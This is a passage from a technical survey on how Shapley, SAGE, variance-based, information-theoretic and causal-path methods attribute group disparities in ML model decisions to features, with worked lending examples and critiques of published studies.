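Neither kind of attribution predicts the effect of dropping a single feature. That effect is $v(D)-v(D\setminus\{i\})$, only one of the many marginal contributions that the Shapley value averages. In the example, dropping income and retraining would leave the gap at 0.30, even though income's attribution is 0.15. Pelegrina and Siraj found a similar mismatch in a classifier that detects forged banknotes from four measurements. Its AUC was 0.940, and they attributed 0.311 of the improvement over random guessing to a measurement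 called variance, but removing variance lowered the AUC by only 0.201. Two other measurements, kurtosis and entropy, had small positive attributions, yet removing both raised the AUC to 0.952.

Retraining also takes a lot of computation. With ten features it requires 1,023 models, and five-fold cross-validation raises the total to 5,115. In another 2024 paper, for the FAccT conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, Pelegrina and colleagues cite the computation needed for training as a reason to look for problematic features before building any model.

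### Retraining to explain a disparity

In *Explaining contributions of features towards unfairness in classifiers*, Pelegrina, Siraj and colleagues (2024) use the disparity itself as the payoff. They trained random forests on subsets of the features in three datasets, always leaving out the protected attribute, and repeated the calculation for different decision thresholds.

On COMPAS, black defendants had a higher false positive rate than white defendants, and age category contributed most to the difference. Among defendants under 25, 66% reoffended and 70% were black, compared with 24% and 42% among those over 45. Age therefore helps predict reoffending but is also a proxy for race. Its contribution was positive at every threshold, while the contributions of prior convictions and charge degree varied widely between cross-validation folds. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to about 0.35 halved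 the gap without any change to the features.

In a dataset of law students, the model predicted a first-attempt pass on the bar exam far more often for white students than for other students. Law school admission test scores contributed most to this gap. There was almost no gap between men and women, and the features' contributions to it were close to zero.

On Adult, marital status and relationship contributed most to the gap in error rates between men and women. The relationship feature includes the values "Husband" and "Wife," so it nearly reveals a person's sex. Removing both features and retraining narrowed the gap, but the researchers did not measure the effect on accuracy. All three experiments used data rebalanced to contain equal numbers of positive and negative cases, and approval rates in such data can differ from those in the original population.

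Pelegrina and colleagues use the absolute value of the disparity as the payoff, which can hide offsetting contributions. Suppose a model that uses only income favors group A by 0.10, a model that uses only repayment history favors group B by 0.10, and a model that uses both has no gap. The absolute payoff is 0.10 for either feature alone and 0 for both together, so each feature gets an attribution of 0. With a signed payoff, income gets +0.10 and repayment history gets −0.10.

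### Average loss

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, define a game for a model's average loss. Their method, SAGE, keeps the model fixed and uses the value function

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(f_\emptyset,Y)\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(f_S(X_S),Y)\bigr],\qquad f_S(x_S)=\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S].$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss and $f_\emptyset$ is the model's mean prediction. The payoff is how much the features in $S$ reduce the average loss relative to predicting the mean for everyone. A positive SAGE value means a feature makes the model more accurate.

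Because average loss is a mean over individuals, linearity makes a feature's SAGE value the mean of its attributions in individual games, where the payoff is the reduction in one person's loss. These attributions differ from attributions of the score. If a clean repayment history raises two applicants' scores equally, it reduces the loss for the one who repays and increases it for the one who defaults. In practice, SAGE estimates the overall value directly, which took 100 to 10,000 times fewer model evaluations than explaining individuals and averaging the results.

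The definition uses conditional filling. If the model is optimal and the loss is cross-entropy, a standard loss for classifiers, this gives the same payoffs as training the best possible model on each subset of features. Covert and colleagues use interventional filling in their experiments because it is easier to compute, but the equivalence with retraining does not hold for that method.

They also tested how well SAGE values predict the results of retraining. For each dataset they retrained models on thousands of random subsets of features, then correlated each model's performance with the sum of its features' SAGE values. The correlation was 0.99 on bank marketing data, 0.96 on German Credit and 0.49 on images of handwritten digits. Scores from removing one feature at a time correlated at only 0.26 on German Credit. The subsets ranged widely in size, so some of the correlation arises because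 models with more features tend to perform better.

To explain a gap in average loss between groups, the bank can calculate SAGE values within each group and subtract. Unlike with mean scores, the baseline terms do not cancel. Suppose 90% of A and 50% of B would repay, the groups are the same size, and the mean prediction is 0.7. Giving everyone that prediction produces an average squared error of 0.13 in A and 0.29 in B. If the full model has errors of 0.08 and 0.20, the features have reduced the gap from 0.16 to 0.12. Their contributions to the gap sum to −0.04, which readers can interpret only if the bank also reports the starting gap of 0.16.

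### Ratios, predictive parity and worst-group accuracy

SHAP's tutorial suggests computing demographic parity, "or any other fairness metric," separately on each feature's attributions. The results sum to the model's overall disparity only if the metric is linear. In the earlier example of a linear score, income's average attribution was +0.05 in A and −0.05 in B, and history's was −0.015 in A and +0.015 in B. Dividing B's attributions by A's gives −1 for both features, and the actual ratio of mean scores, 0.58/0.65 ≈ 0.89, can't be recovered from these values.

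Making the ratio the payoff solves the problem:

| Features known | Mean score in A | Mean score in B | Ratio B/A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.615 | 0.615 | 1.000 |
| Income | 0.665 | 0.565 | 0.850 |
| History | 0.600 | 0.630 | 1.050 |
| Both | 0.650 | 0.580 | 0.892 |

On average over the two orders, income lowers the ratio by 0.154 and history raises it by 0.046. Together they account for the fall from 1 to 0.892.

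Predictive parity raises a further difficulty because it counts repayments only among the applicants the model approves. With no features available, every applicant gets the same score, so the bank approves everyone or no one. If it approves no one, the positive predictive value is undefined (zero divided by zero). If it approves everyone in the original table of 200 applicants, the value is 0.60 in A and 0.40 in B, a gap of 0.20. The bank's actual model has a value of 0.80 in both groups, so the attributions sum to −0.20 and explain how the features remove the gap that approving everyone would produce. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues measure each rate relative to that of a random classifier, which provides a baseline when there are no features. The value could still be undefined for a model with one weak feature, since that model might approve no one.

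Adding or removing features can change which group worst-group accuracy measures. For example, if one feature is useful only for group A and another only for group B, the worst-served group can depend on which of the two the model uses.

| Features known | Accuracy in A | Accuracy in B | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A's feature | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B's feature | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
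| Both | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Each feature gets 0.15, because worst-group accuracy improves only when both are present. If the bank instead explains accuracy in B, the group that the full model serves worst, B's feature gets all 0.30 and A's feature gets nothing. Both calculations are correct. The metric-level attributions explain the rise in worst-group accuracy from 0.50 to 0.80, which also required A's feature. Raising it above 0.80 requires more accurate predictions for B, so a developer with that aim should look at the attributions for B alone.

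### Dividing the gap by variance

*How Biased are Your Features?* (Ghosh, Basu and Meel, 2022) proposes a different decomposition, the Fairness Influence Function, which uses the variance of the model's decisions to divide a disparity among individual features and combinations of features. It is unrelated to the influence functions that trace predictions to training data.

Let $p_g$ be the approval rate in group $g$. A yes-or-no decision has variance $V_g=p_g(1-p_g)$, and dividing this by the refusal rate gives back $p_g$. The demographic parity difference is therefore a difference between two scaled variances:

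$$p_A-p_B=\frac{V_A}{1-p_A}-\frac{V_B}{1-p_B}.$$

Statisticians have long had a way to divide a variance among inputs. The contribution of a single feature is the variance of the average decision as that feature changes. The contribution of a pair is the variance that the two features explain jointly, minus what each explains alone. In general,

$$V_{g,S}=\operatorname{Var}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[\hat Y\mid X_S,G=g]\bigr)-\sum_{S'\subset S}V_{g,S'},$$

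where the sum runs over the smaller non-empty subsets of $S$. The influence of $S$ on the gap is then

$$w_S=\frac{V_{A,S}}{1-p_A}-\frac{V_{B,S}}{1-p_B},$$

with A as the group that the model favors. These influences add up to the gap. Ghosh and colleagues interpret a positive value as increasing the disparity and a negative value as reducing it.

This approach is related to SAGE. Covert and colleagues show that if the target is the model's own output and the loss is squared error, the SAGE payoff for $S$ equals $\operatorname{Var}(\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_S])$. However, SAGE's Shapley values divide the effect of an interaction among the features involved, while the Fairness Influence Function lists it separately.

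Ghosh and colleagues illustrate the method with a simulated health insurer. A decision tree checks an applicant's fitness and then their income, and it requires a higher income from less fit people. It doesn't use age, but it approves 69.5% of young applicants and 16.5% of elderly ones, a gap of 0.53. The method attributes 0.355 to fitness, 0.098 to income and 0.055 to the two jointly. These add up to about 0.02 less than the gap because of estimation error.

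The researchers then lowered the income requirement for less fit applicants from 0.69 to 0.55. Elderly applicants in the simulation tend to be less fit but have higher incomes, so the change let many more of them qualify, and the gap fell to 0.001. The influences became −0.388 for income, 0.322 for fitness and 0.07 for the two jointly. The new income rule offsets the disadvantage from fitness without removing it.

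The list of interactions can be hard to use on real data. For a neural network that predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic, the gap between the sexes was 0.83. The researchers list the six largest influences, which range from −0.935 to 0.261, and combine the rest into a remainder of 3.212, almost four times the gap.

The method also fails when a model approves everyone in one group and no one in the other. The gap is then 1, but decisions don't vary within either group, so there is no variance to divide among the features. Ghosh and colleagues set every feature's influence to zero and assign the whole gap to the protected attribute. That does not follow, since a model that uses only income would make the same decisions if everyone in A had a high income and everyone in B a low one.

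### Comparisons with SHAP

To estimate the influences, Ghosh and colleagues wrote an algorithm called FairXplainer. Within each group, it approximates the model by a sum of smooth functions of single features and pairs of features. They compared it with Lundberg's averaged SHAP values by adding up each method's attributions and measuring how far the total was from the true gap. These are the median errors for two of the four model types they tested:

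| Dataset | Logistic regression, SHAP | Logistic regression, FairXplainer | Decision tree, SHAP | Decision tree, FairXplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic | 2.018 | 0.003 | 0.018 | 0.079 |
| German Credit | 0.361 | Timed out | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| COMPAS | 0.468 | 0.056 | 0.041 | 0.055 |
| Adult | 2.751 | 0.011 | 0.027 | 0.081 |

FairXplainer did much better on logistic regression, and SHAP did slightly better on decision trees. However, SHAP's errors on logistic regression are too large for an explanation of approval rates. A difference between two average probabilities lies between −1 and 1, so it can differ from a gap between 0 and 1 by at most 2. The SHAP values were almost certainly on another scale, probably log-odds. Attributions of the decisions themselves would add up to the gap, apart from sampling error.

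Even if the attributions summed exactly to the gap, that would be little evidence that each one is correct, because a method that assigned the whole gap to whichever feature came first alphabetically would also have no error on this test.

A second comparison comes closer to testing the attributions. The researchers set the coefficients of a logistic regression to zero one at a time and recorded how the gap changed. On COMPAS and Adult, these changes correlated more strongly with FairXplainer's values than with SHAP's, especially for the top-ranked features. Each correlation covers only two to six features, and with two features it is always 1 or −1 unless their values are tied. Setting a coefficient to zero also shifts everyone's score relative to the approval threshold, which can change the gap even if the feature has the same distribution in both groups.

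Ghosh and colleagues also report that SHAP cannot explain predictive parity, because the artificial people it creates by filling in features have no true labels. This limitation comes from the software they used, not from Shapley values. SAGE fills in a person's features but keeps that person's real label, and a game for predictive parity can do the same. Ghosh and colleagues instead separate approved from refused applicants and decompose the variance of the true label within each set. Among approved applicants, this shows which features are associated with repayment, but not which features led the model to approve them.

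### A case where the methods disagree

Suppose the bank approves an applicant only if their paperwork is complete ($X_1=1$) and their credit record is clean ($X_2=1$), so the decision is $X_1X_2$. Half the applicants in each group have complete paperwork. In group A, 80% have a clean record, compared with 40% in group B. The two features are independent within each group, so the approval rate is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 in A and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 in B, a gap of 0.20.

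With the whole population as baseline, averaged interventional Shapley values attribute all of the gap to the credit record. If only the paperwork is known, the groups have equal average outputs, because paperwork has the same distribution in both. If only the record is known, the averages are 0.40 and 0.20, so the record contributes the full gap of 0.20 whichever feature is added first.

For the variance method, the calculation is as follows:

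| | Paperwork | Record | Interaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance in A | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Divided by A's refusal rate, 0.60 | 0.267 | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.40 |
| Variance in B | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Divided by B's refusal rate, 0.80 | 0.050 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.20 |
| Influence on the gap | 0.217 | −0.008 | −0.008 | 0.20 |

The method attributes more than the whole gap to paperwork, the one feature on which the groups do not differ. It gives the credit record a slightly negative influence, as if the record reduced the disparity. If a bank followed this explanation and helped every applicant complete their paperwork, the approval rates would rise to 0.80 and 0.40, and the gap would double. Equalizing the share of clean credit records across the groups would close the gap.

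The result also depends on how the bank codes its decisions. The same disparity can be expressed as a gap in refusal rates, 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20. Recoding leaves the variances unchanged, but the method then divides them by the approval rates. Paperwork's influence becomes 0.04/0.20 − 0.16/0.40 = −0.20, and the influences of the record and the interaction each become +0.20. The Shapley attribution for the record is 0.20 under either coding.

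The best defense of the variance method is that it shows what separates approved from refused applicants within each group, rather than what explains the gap between groups. Most people in A have a clean record, so whether they get a loan depends mainly on paperwork, which on its own explains two-thirds of the variance in A's decisions. In B, paperwork on its own explains only a quarter, because many applicants would fail on their record anyway. This is a real difference between the groups, and averaged Shapley values do not show it. The shares also stay the same when the bank counts refusals instead of approvals. The problem is that the method then divides the variances by the refusal rates and treats the results as parts of the gap. A bank could skip that step, report the shares for each group, and use the Shapley attributions to explain the gap.

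## What a feature's share of a disparity says about cause

Suppose an audit of a bank's model finds that income accounts for 60% of the gap between two groups. Equalizing income would close 60% of the gap if four things are true: the features' shares add up to the gap, income's share equals the effect of equalizing income, the other features don't change when income does, and the bank does not retrain its model.

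Suppose a bank's score is 0.2 + 0.5 × income + 0.4 × savings. Mean income is 0.60 in group A and 0.48 in group B, and mean savings are 0.60 and 0.50, so the mean scores are 0.74 and 0.64. Income contributes 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.06 to the gap of 0.10. If the bank's records understate incomes in B by 0.12 on average, correcting them raises B's mean score by 0.06 and closes 60% of the gap.

### From a share to a remedy

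Shapley values add up only to the quantity that the audit explained. If the audit explained the gap in mean scores, correcting the incomes might close all of the gap in approval rates or none of it, depending on the threshold. And if loan officers can override the model, its features may account for only part of the gap in final decisions.

A feature's share of a disparity equals the effect of equalizing that feature between the groups if the model is additive and the audit used interventional filling. Interactions between features break this equality. Suppose the bank approves only applicants with both a high income and a clean record. In group A, 80% of applicants have a high income and 80% have a clean record. In group B, both figures are 40%. Income and record are independent within each group, so the approval rates are 0.64 and 0.16. The two features play identical roles, so each gets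 half of the 0.48 gap. But raising the high-income rate in B to 80% lifts B's approval rate only to 0.32, which closes a third of the gap, while lowering the rate in A to 40% would close two-thirds. The Shapley value is the average of these two effects and need not match the effect of any actual policy. Under conditional filling, the equality can fail even in a linear model, because a feature that the model ignores can receive a share.

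Correcting a record changes only one input, but raising people's actual incomes can also raise their savings. If each extra unit of income adds half a unit of savings, the same rise of 0.12 in B's mean income adds 0.06 to its mean savings. The score gap then narrows by 0.084, instead of the 0.06 from correcting records.

It is even harder to predict the effect on something outside the model, such as actual repayment. Economists have long used the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, which multiplies a regression coefficient by the difference between group means, much as Shapley attribution does for a linear model. *Estimation Strategies for Causal Decomposition Analysis with Allowability Specifications* (Jackson, Chang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts such statistical decompositions with causal ones, which estimate how much of a gap would remain if an intervention equalized one factor. A causal estimate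 requires, among other things, data complete enough to rule out hidden common causes of the factor and the outcome.

They applied the causal version to 25,287 patients with high blood pressure in a Johns Hopkins health system. About six months after a visit, 53% of Black patients and 48% of white patients had uncontrolled hypertension. Doctors had stepped up treatment less often for Black patients, by 1.9 percentage points after adjustment for clinical factors, age and sex. Equalizing treatment would have barely reduced the disparity, probably because the difference in treatment was small.

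Retraining can undo a remedy that would have worked on the old model. Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, imagine clerks who set interest rates at $\beta_0-x_1-z$, where $x_1$ is relative salary and $z$ encodes race, with higher values for white applicants. A model trained on these rates has no use for zip code, $x_2$, even though zip code has a correlation of $r$ with race. If the lender deletes race and retrains, the new model is

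$$\hat y=\beta_0-x_1-r\,x_2.$$

Salary is uncorrelated with race in this example, so race accounted for the whole racial gap in mean rates. If race and zip code are scaled to have the same variance, the new model still has $r^2$ times the old gap, or 64% of it if $r=0.8$. If the lender had kept the old model and entered the same value of $z$ for everyone, the gap would have closed.

### Functional use and statistical dependence

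Whether a model uses an attribute and whether its output varies with that attribute are separate questions. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, define several kinds of relevance by stating what it would mean for a feature to be irrelevant. A feature $j$ is functionally irrelevant to a model $f$ if the other features alone determine the output everywhere:

$$f(x)=g(x_{-j})\quad\text{for all }x.$$

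It is statistically irrelevant if the output is independent of it. For a protected attribute, that is demographic parity. Neither condition implies the other.

A model's attribution to sex can be zero while most of the disparity between the sexes remains. Begley and colleagues retrained a network to ignore sex, so its output had no functional dependence on sex and the attribution to sex was zero. But with marital status and relationship as proxies, it agreed with the original network on more than 98% of the test cases, and the demographic parity difference fell only from 0.193 to 0.184. An auditor who took the zero attribution as a sign of parity would have missed a gap about 95% as large as the original.

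Conditional attribution often picks up this kind of dependence, but *Beyond Demographic Parity* gives an example in which it also returns zero. An input $X_1$ takes the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 with equal probability, and the protected attribute is its square, $X_2=X_1^2$, so there are two groups, with values 1 and 4. The model is $\beta_0+\beta_1X_1$. The interventional Shapley value of $X_2$ is zero because the model ignores it. The conditional value is

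$$\phi_2=\frac{\beta_1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[X_1\mid X_2=x_2],$$

which is also zero, since the positive and negative values of $X_1$ cancel within each group.

The output still depends on the group. With $\beta_0=0.5$ and $\beta_1=0.2$, people in one group score 0.3 or 0.7, and people in the other score 0.1 or 0.9. Both groups average 0.5, so there is no gap in mean scores. But if the bank approves scores above 0.8, it approves nobody in the first group and half of the second. Conditional attribution of the approval decision assigns half of this 0.50 gap to the protected attribute, while interventional attribution still assigns none of it to that attribute.

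The paper also proves that zero attribution does establish independence for a linear model whose features are all independent of one another. But requiring independent features rules out proxies, which are the main reason to worry about a model that does not use the protected attribute.

### Potential contributions

An outside auditor may have only a table of features and decisions, with no way to run the model on altered inputs. *Quantifying Feature Contributions to Overall Disparity Using Information Theory* (Dutta, Venkatesh and Grover, 2022) proposes a measure for this situation. It defines disparity as the mutual information $I(G;\hat Y)$, the number of bits that a decision reveals about a person's group. This disparity is zero under demographic parity and reaches one bit if the decision always reveals which of two equally large groups a person belongs to.

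Their measure draws on partial information decomposition. This theory divides the information that two variables carry about a third into four parts: what only one of them carries, what only the other carries, what both carry (redundant information), and what emerges only from the two together (synergistic information). Here the two variables are the decision and a set of features $X_S$, and the third is the group. The value function is the redundant part,

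$$v(S)=I(G;\hat Y)-\mathrm{Uni}(G:\hat Y\mid X_S),$$

where $\mathrm{Uni}$ is the information about the group that the decision contains and $X_S$ does not. The Shapley values of this game are the features' potential contributions.

For comparison, Dutta and colleagues also define an interventional contribution, for which the auditor runs the model with the absent features held constant. Their thought experiments are about student admissions, in which the group $G$ and the student's ability $U$ are independent fair coin flips, each 0 or 1. All results are in bits.

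| Features | Decision | Disparity | Interventional contributions | Potential contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1=G+U$, $X_2=G+U$ | $X_1$ | 0.5 | 0.5 and 0 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| $X_1=G+U$, $X_2=U$ | $X_1-X_2$ | 1 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.75 and 0.25 |
| $X_1=G$, $X_2=U$ | 1 if $X_1\ne X_2$, else 0 | 0 | 0.5 and −0.5 | 0 and 0 |

The two identical course scores behave like income and postcode in the earlier example. The interventional result correctly describes the mechanism. The potential contributions split the credit between the two scores, which is a sign that retraining on $X_2$ alone could bring back the whole disparity.

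When the decision is $X_1-X_2$, ability alone provides no information about the group, but subtracting it from $X_1$ leaves exactly the group. Ability therefore receives a quarter of a bit under both measures.

The model in the last row uses group membership, but its decisions are statistically independent of group. It admits high-ability students from one group and low-ability students from the other. Only the interventional contributions reveal that the model uses group membership.

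If people make the final decisions, the potential contributions may add up to less than the disparity. Dutta and colleagues call the remainder unexplained disparity, meaning information about the group that reached the decision other than through the recorded features. Because mutual information has no sign, their measure cannot show which group a feature favors. The contributions are also only "potential" because the auditor cannot check whether changing a feature would change the decisions.

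### Causal paths

None of these measures explains why the groups differ on a feature. For that, an analyst needs a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. *Fairness in Decision-Making* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2018) uses one to divide a gap into three parts. The direct effect runs straight from the protected attribute to the decision. The indirect effect passes through mediators, variables that the attribute influences. The spurious effect comes from common causes of the attribute and the decision.

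With $m$ for the mediators and $c$ for the common causes, one version of their formula is

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{direct}&=\sum_{c,m}\bigl[P(y\mid A,m,c)-P(y\mid B,m,c)\bigr]P(m\mid B,c)\,P(c\mid B)\\
\text{indirect}&=\sum_{c,m}P(y\mid A,m,c)\bigl[P(m\mid A,c)-P(m\mid B,c)\bigr]P(c\mid B)\\
\text{spurious}&=\sum_{c,m}P(y\mid A,m,c)\,P(m\mid A,c)\bigl[P(c\mid A)-P(c\mid B)\bigr].
\end{aligned}$$

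The first line replaces how decisions treat group B with how they treat group A, the second replaces B's mediators with A's, and the third does the same for the common causes. Adding the lines cancels the intermediate terms and leaves the gap between A and B. Starting from A instead of B can give different numbers unless the system is linear.

A spurious disparity is a real difference in outcomes that group membership does not cause. In one of Zhang and Bareinboim's examples, a company hires on education alone, in a society where education reduces religious participation. The company therefore hires nonbelievers and rejects believers. Changing an applicant's religion would not change the hiring decision, so measures of the causal effect of religion are zero, and the formula correctly classifies the whole gap as spurious.

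In another simulation, with a gap of 0.352, Zhang and Bareinboim calculate that eliminating the direct effect would reduce the gap to 0.277, eliminating the indirect effect to 0.306, and eliminating the spurious effect to 0.121. They get each figure by subtracting one effect from the total gap, which assumes that the other two effects keep their values. That again requires everything else to stay the same.

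Pan, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Algorithmic Fairness Through Fairness-Aware Causal Path Decomposition*, divide the gap more finely by using paths instead of features as the players in a Shapley game, including paths through common causes. They fit a regression that predicts each feature from the features before it in the graph, and keep each person's residuals. To find the worth of a set of paths, they send the person's real group along those paths and a randomly drawn group along the rest, recalculate the features, and run the model. They then average each path's Shapley values within each group and take the difference between the groups, as Lundberg did for features.

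One analysis used US health survey data to explain the gap between white and non-white people in predicted 15-year survival. Ordinary interventional attribution assigned 0.0099 to sedimentation rate, a blood test for inflammation. The path method assigned 0.0060 to the path that runs from race through sedimentation rate to the prediction, and 0.0031 to a path that also passes through economic status. If the causal graph is right, about a third of the test's contribution runs through economic status, which a policy on poverty might change.

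That condition is hard to meet, because data alone often cannot determine the direction of an arrow. When an undetermined arrow makes the order of features ambiguous, Pan and colleagues merge the features involved and treat them as one. On synthetic data, their estimates were at least as close to the true path contributions as those of an earlier method, but they gave both methods the true graph, so the test doesn't show what happens when the graph is wrong. For the real datasets, they used graphs from previous papers, except for COMPAS, where they ran a discovery algorithm and corrected some arrows by hand.

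The three sums above equal the causal effects only if there are no hidden common causes. If there are, one option is partial identification, which means finding the range of values consistent with the data. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) does this for direct, indirect and spurious effects.

The meaning of "direct" also depends on which variables the graph includes. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) reports that women in the Adult dataset are about 19 percentage points more likely than men to have a low income, and attributes about 16 points to a direct effect of gender. Any influence of gender that runs through a variable missing from the graph, such as a career break, counts toward those 16 points. *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and *Causally Fair Generation with Large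 Language Models* (2026) extend the three-part division to generative models.

Some researchers doubt that an effect of race is well defined, since it is unclear what intervention would change a person's race. *Graph-based causal variance decompositions* (2026) therefore interprets its group component as a contrast between groups along specified pathways. Another solution is to intervene only on variables that a policy could change. *Assessing Racial Disparities in Healthcare Expenditures via Mediator Distribution Shifts* (2025) estimates how much a spending gap would shrink if the disadvantaged group had the other group's distribution of one mediator, such as insurance coverage, while the other mediators were held fixed.

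### Features judged legitimate

A causal graph does not show which paths are acceptable. In the hiring example, the company can defend the gap if the court accepts education as a legitimate requirement, but the size of the spurious effect is irrelevant to whether the court should accept it. Researchers build such judgments into their methods in different ways. *Procedural Fairness Through Decoupling Objectionable Data Generating Components* (2023) describes one proposal in which a path counts as discriminatory unless a "resolving" mediator blocks it, and another that measures only the effects along paths marked as problematic.

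Jackson and colleagues require the analyst to list "allowable" covariates separately for the outcome and the intervention. In the hypertension study, age and sex were allowable reasons for a difference in outcomes. Blood pressure, diabetes and similar clinical factors were allowable reasons for treating patients differently. Insurance type and neighborhood deprivation were on neither list, so the analysis used them only to adjust for confounding. Moving a covariate from one list to another changes the disparity that the method reports, even when the data stay the same.

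Grabowicz and colleagues object that approving a path doesn't limit how much influence can flow through it. If a court accepts zip code as a legitimate factor in setting interest rates, the retrained lending model could use it as a substitute for race. They propose removing the influence of the protected attribute while keeping every other feature's influence at its original level. For the lender, that gives $\beta_0-x_1$, in which zip code has no role because it had none before. This method requires a trustworthy model of the original decisions, though not a causal graph, and it leaves in place any discrimination that already shaped the other features.

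### Attribution as a description of a fixed model

The best defense of attribution without a causal graph is that it is already causal, but about a smaller system. Janzing and colleagues distinguish a person's true features from the values that someone enters into the algorithm. However the true features affect one another, the entered values cause the output. Setting some inputs by hand, while the rest keep their usual distribution, therefore gives

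$$\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)]=\mathbb{E}[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})],$$

where $do$ marks an intervention. The right-hand side is the interventional value function, so an auditor can calculate it without knowing whether income affects savings.

That is enough to describe a deployed model, and to locate faults in its inputs, such as the understated incomes in SHAP's simulated lender.

Conditional attribution can also help people decide what to investigate. Chen and colleagues simulated drug responses that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, trained a sparse linear model to predict them, and ranked the genes by attribution. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 than the interventional one because it assigned some credit to correlated genes that the model had left out. A biologist would then test the top-ranked genes in the laboratory. A bank could likewise use conditional attributions to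 choose which features to investigate, but it would need separate evidence that changing any of them would narrow the gap.

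## Equal outcome rates with different attributions

Two groups can have the same approval rate for different reasons. In SHAP's simulated lender, one fault raised women's predicted risk and another lowered it, so the overall gap nearly vanished. In *Beyond Demographic Parity*, Carlos Mougan and colleagues argue that a model can satisfy demographic parity in this way and still violate the older ideal of equal treatment regardless of protected characteristics. They trace this ideal to liberal philosophers such as Robert Nozick and use attributions to define it mathematically.

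### Equal treatment as independence

Let $\phi(X)=(\phi_1(X),\dots,\phi_d(X))$ be the list of a person's attributions, one for each feature. A model achieves equal treatment if this list is statistically independent of the group:

$$\phi(X)\perp G.$$

In other words, the joint distribution of attributions is the same in every group. This implies strict demographic parity, $f(X)\perp G$. By efficiency, a person's output is the sum of their attributions plus a constant shared by everyone. Anything calculated from the attributions, including the output and any approval decision based on it, therefore also has the same distribution in every group.

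The proof needs the joint distribution, because comparing attributions one feature at a time can miss a disparity. Mougan and colleagues give the example of a model $X_1-X_2$, where the features are independent 0/1 coin flips. The first group is everyone whose flips match, and the second is everyone whose flips differ. Each feature's attribution is +½ or −½ with equal probability in both groups. But the score is always 0 in the first group and either 1 or −1 in the second. If the bank approves positive scores, it approves nobody in the first group and half of the second.

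### Attributions that cancel

The converse is false, because a model can satisfy demographic parity without equal treatment. In the main example from *Beyond Demographic Parity*, two features swap distributions between the groups. Let $H$ be a normal variable with mean 2 and variance 1, and let $L$ be uniform between −3 and −1. In group A, $X_1=H$ and $X_2=L$. In group B, $X_1=L$ and $X_2=H$. The model adds the two features, so the score is $H+L$ in both groups and has the same distribution.

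If the groups are the same size, each feature has a population mean of zero. With interventional filling and the whole population as the baseline, each attribution then equals the feature's value.

| | Mean attribution of $X_1$ | Mean attribution of $X_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | +2 | −2 | 0 |
| Group B | −2 | +2 | 0 |
| Difference | +4 | −4 | 0 |

Mougan and colleagues get different numbers because they subtract the mean of $H$ from $H$ and the mean of $L$ from $L$, so every attribution averages zero in both groups. The distributions still differ, since one is normal and the other uniform, and the conclusion stands. However, the centering hides the large contributions of +4 and −4. Their values are wrong for interventional filling, although they present them as correct for both kinds. The values are almost exactly right for conditional filling, because either feature nearly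 always reveals a person's group, and conditional filling then draws the missing feature from that group.

Contributions that cancel matter in practice to a bank because retraining the model could easily upset the balance. If the weight on $X_1$ rose from 1 to 1.5, the mean score would become +1 in group A and −1 in group B.

The groups' mean attributions can also be equal. Suppose a bank scores applicants by adding their income and repayment history, both measured relative to the population average, and approves those with positive scores. In group A, everyone has an average history, and income is +1 or −1 with equal probability. In group B, everyone has an average income, and history is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The bank approves half of each group. Income's attribution is +1 or −1 in A and always 0 in B, so its mean is 0 in both groups. History's mean attribution is also 0 in both.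 Lundberg's subtraction therefore gives zero for both features, even though income decides every application in A and none in B.

### Testing with a classifier

To test for equal treatment, Mougan and colleagues check whether a second model can guess people's groups from their attributions. The procedure has five steps:

1. Train the original model on a third of the data, unless it is already trained.
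2. Calculate attributions for another third, and train a classifier, called the inspector, to predict each person's group from them.
3. Measure the inspector's AUC on the remaining third.
4. Test whether the AUC is above one half. They use the Brunner–Munzel test, which compares ranks and doesn't assume that the two groups' scores have distributions of the same shape.
5. If it is, explain the inspector, for instance by reading its coefficients.

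If attributions are independent of the group, any classifier that predicts the group from them ranks a random member of A above a random member of B half the time, so the right benchmark for the AUC is one half. Accuracy would be a worse measure because a classifier could score 80% by always guessing a group that makes up 80% of the population. In simulations for Mougan's thesis, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, the AUC test detected real differences more often than an accuracy test did, especially when the groups were unequal in size.

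An AUC of one half does not establish equal treatment, because the inspector may be too weak. The main experiments use logistic regression, which ranks people by a weighted sum of their attributions. In the income and history example, every list of attributions is exactly as common in its group as the list with all signs reversed, so any weighted sum has an AUC of one half. A small decision tree, however, could identify everyone's group. In the swapped-features example, logistic regression separates the groups almost perfectly with interventional attributions but has an AUC of one half with conditional ones.

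Mougan and colleagues compared the two kinds of filling on census data and found AUCs that agreed to about five decimal places. But both the model and the inspector were linear, so the result is weak evidence about cases like this one.

### Results on synthetic and census data

The synthetic experiments show that the test can distinguish a feature that merely differs between groups from one that the model uses. Mougan and colleagues generated 10,000 people with three features, only the third of which was correlated with the group. The inspector's AUC rose with that correlation when the outcome depended on all three features, but stayed near one half when the outcome depended only on the first two. In the second case, a classifier trained on the raw features gave a false positive because it could identify the groups from the third feature, which the model did not use.

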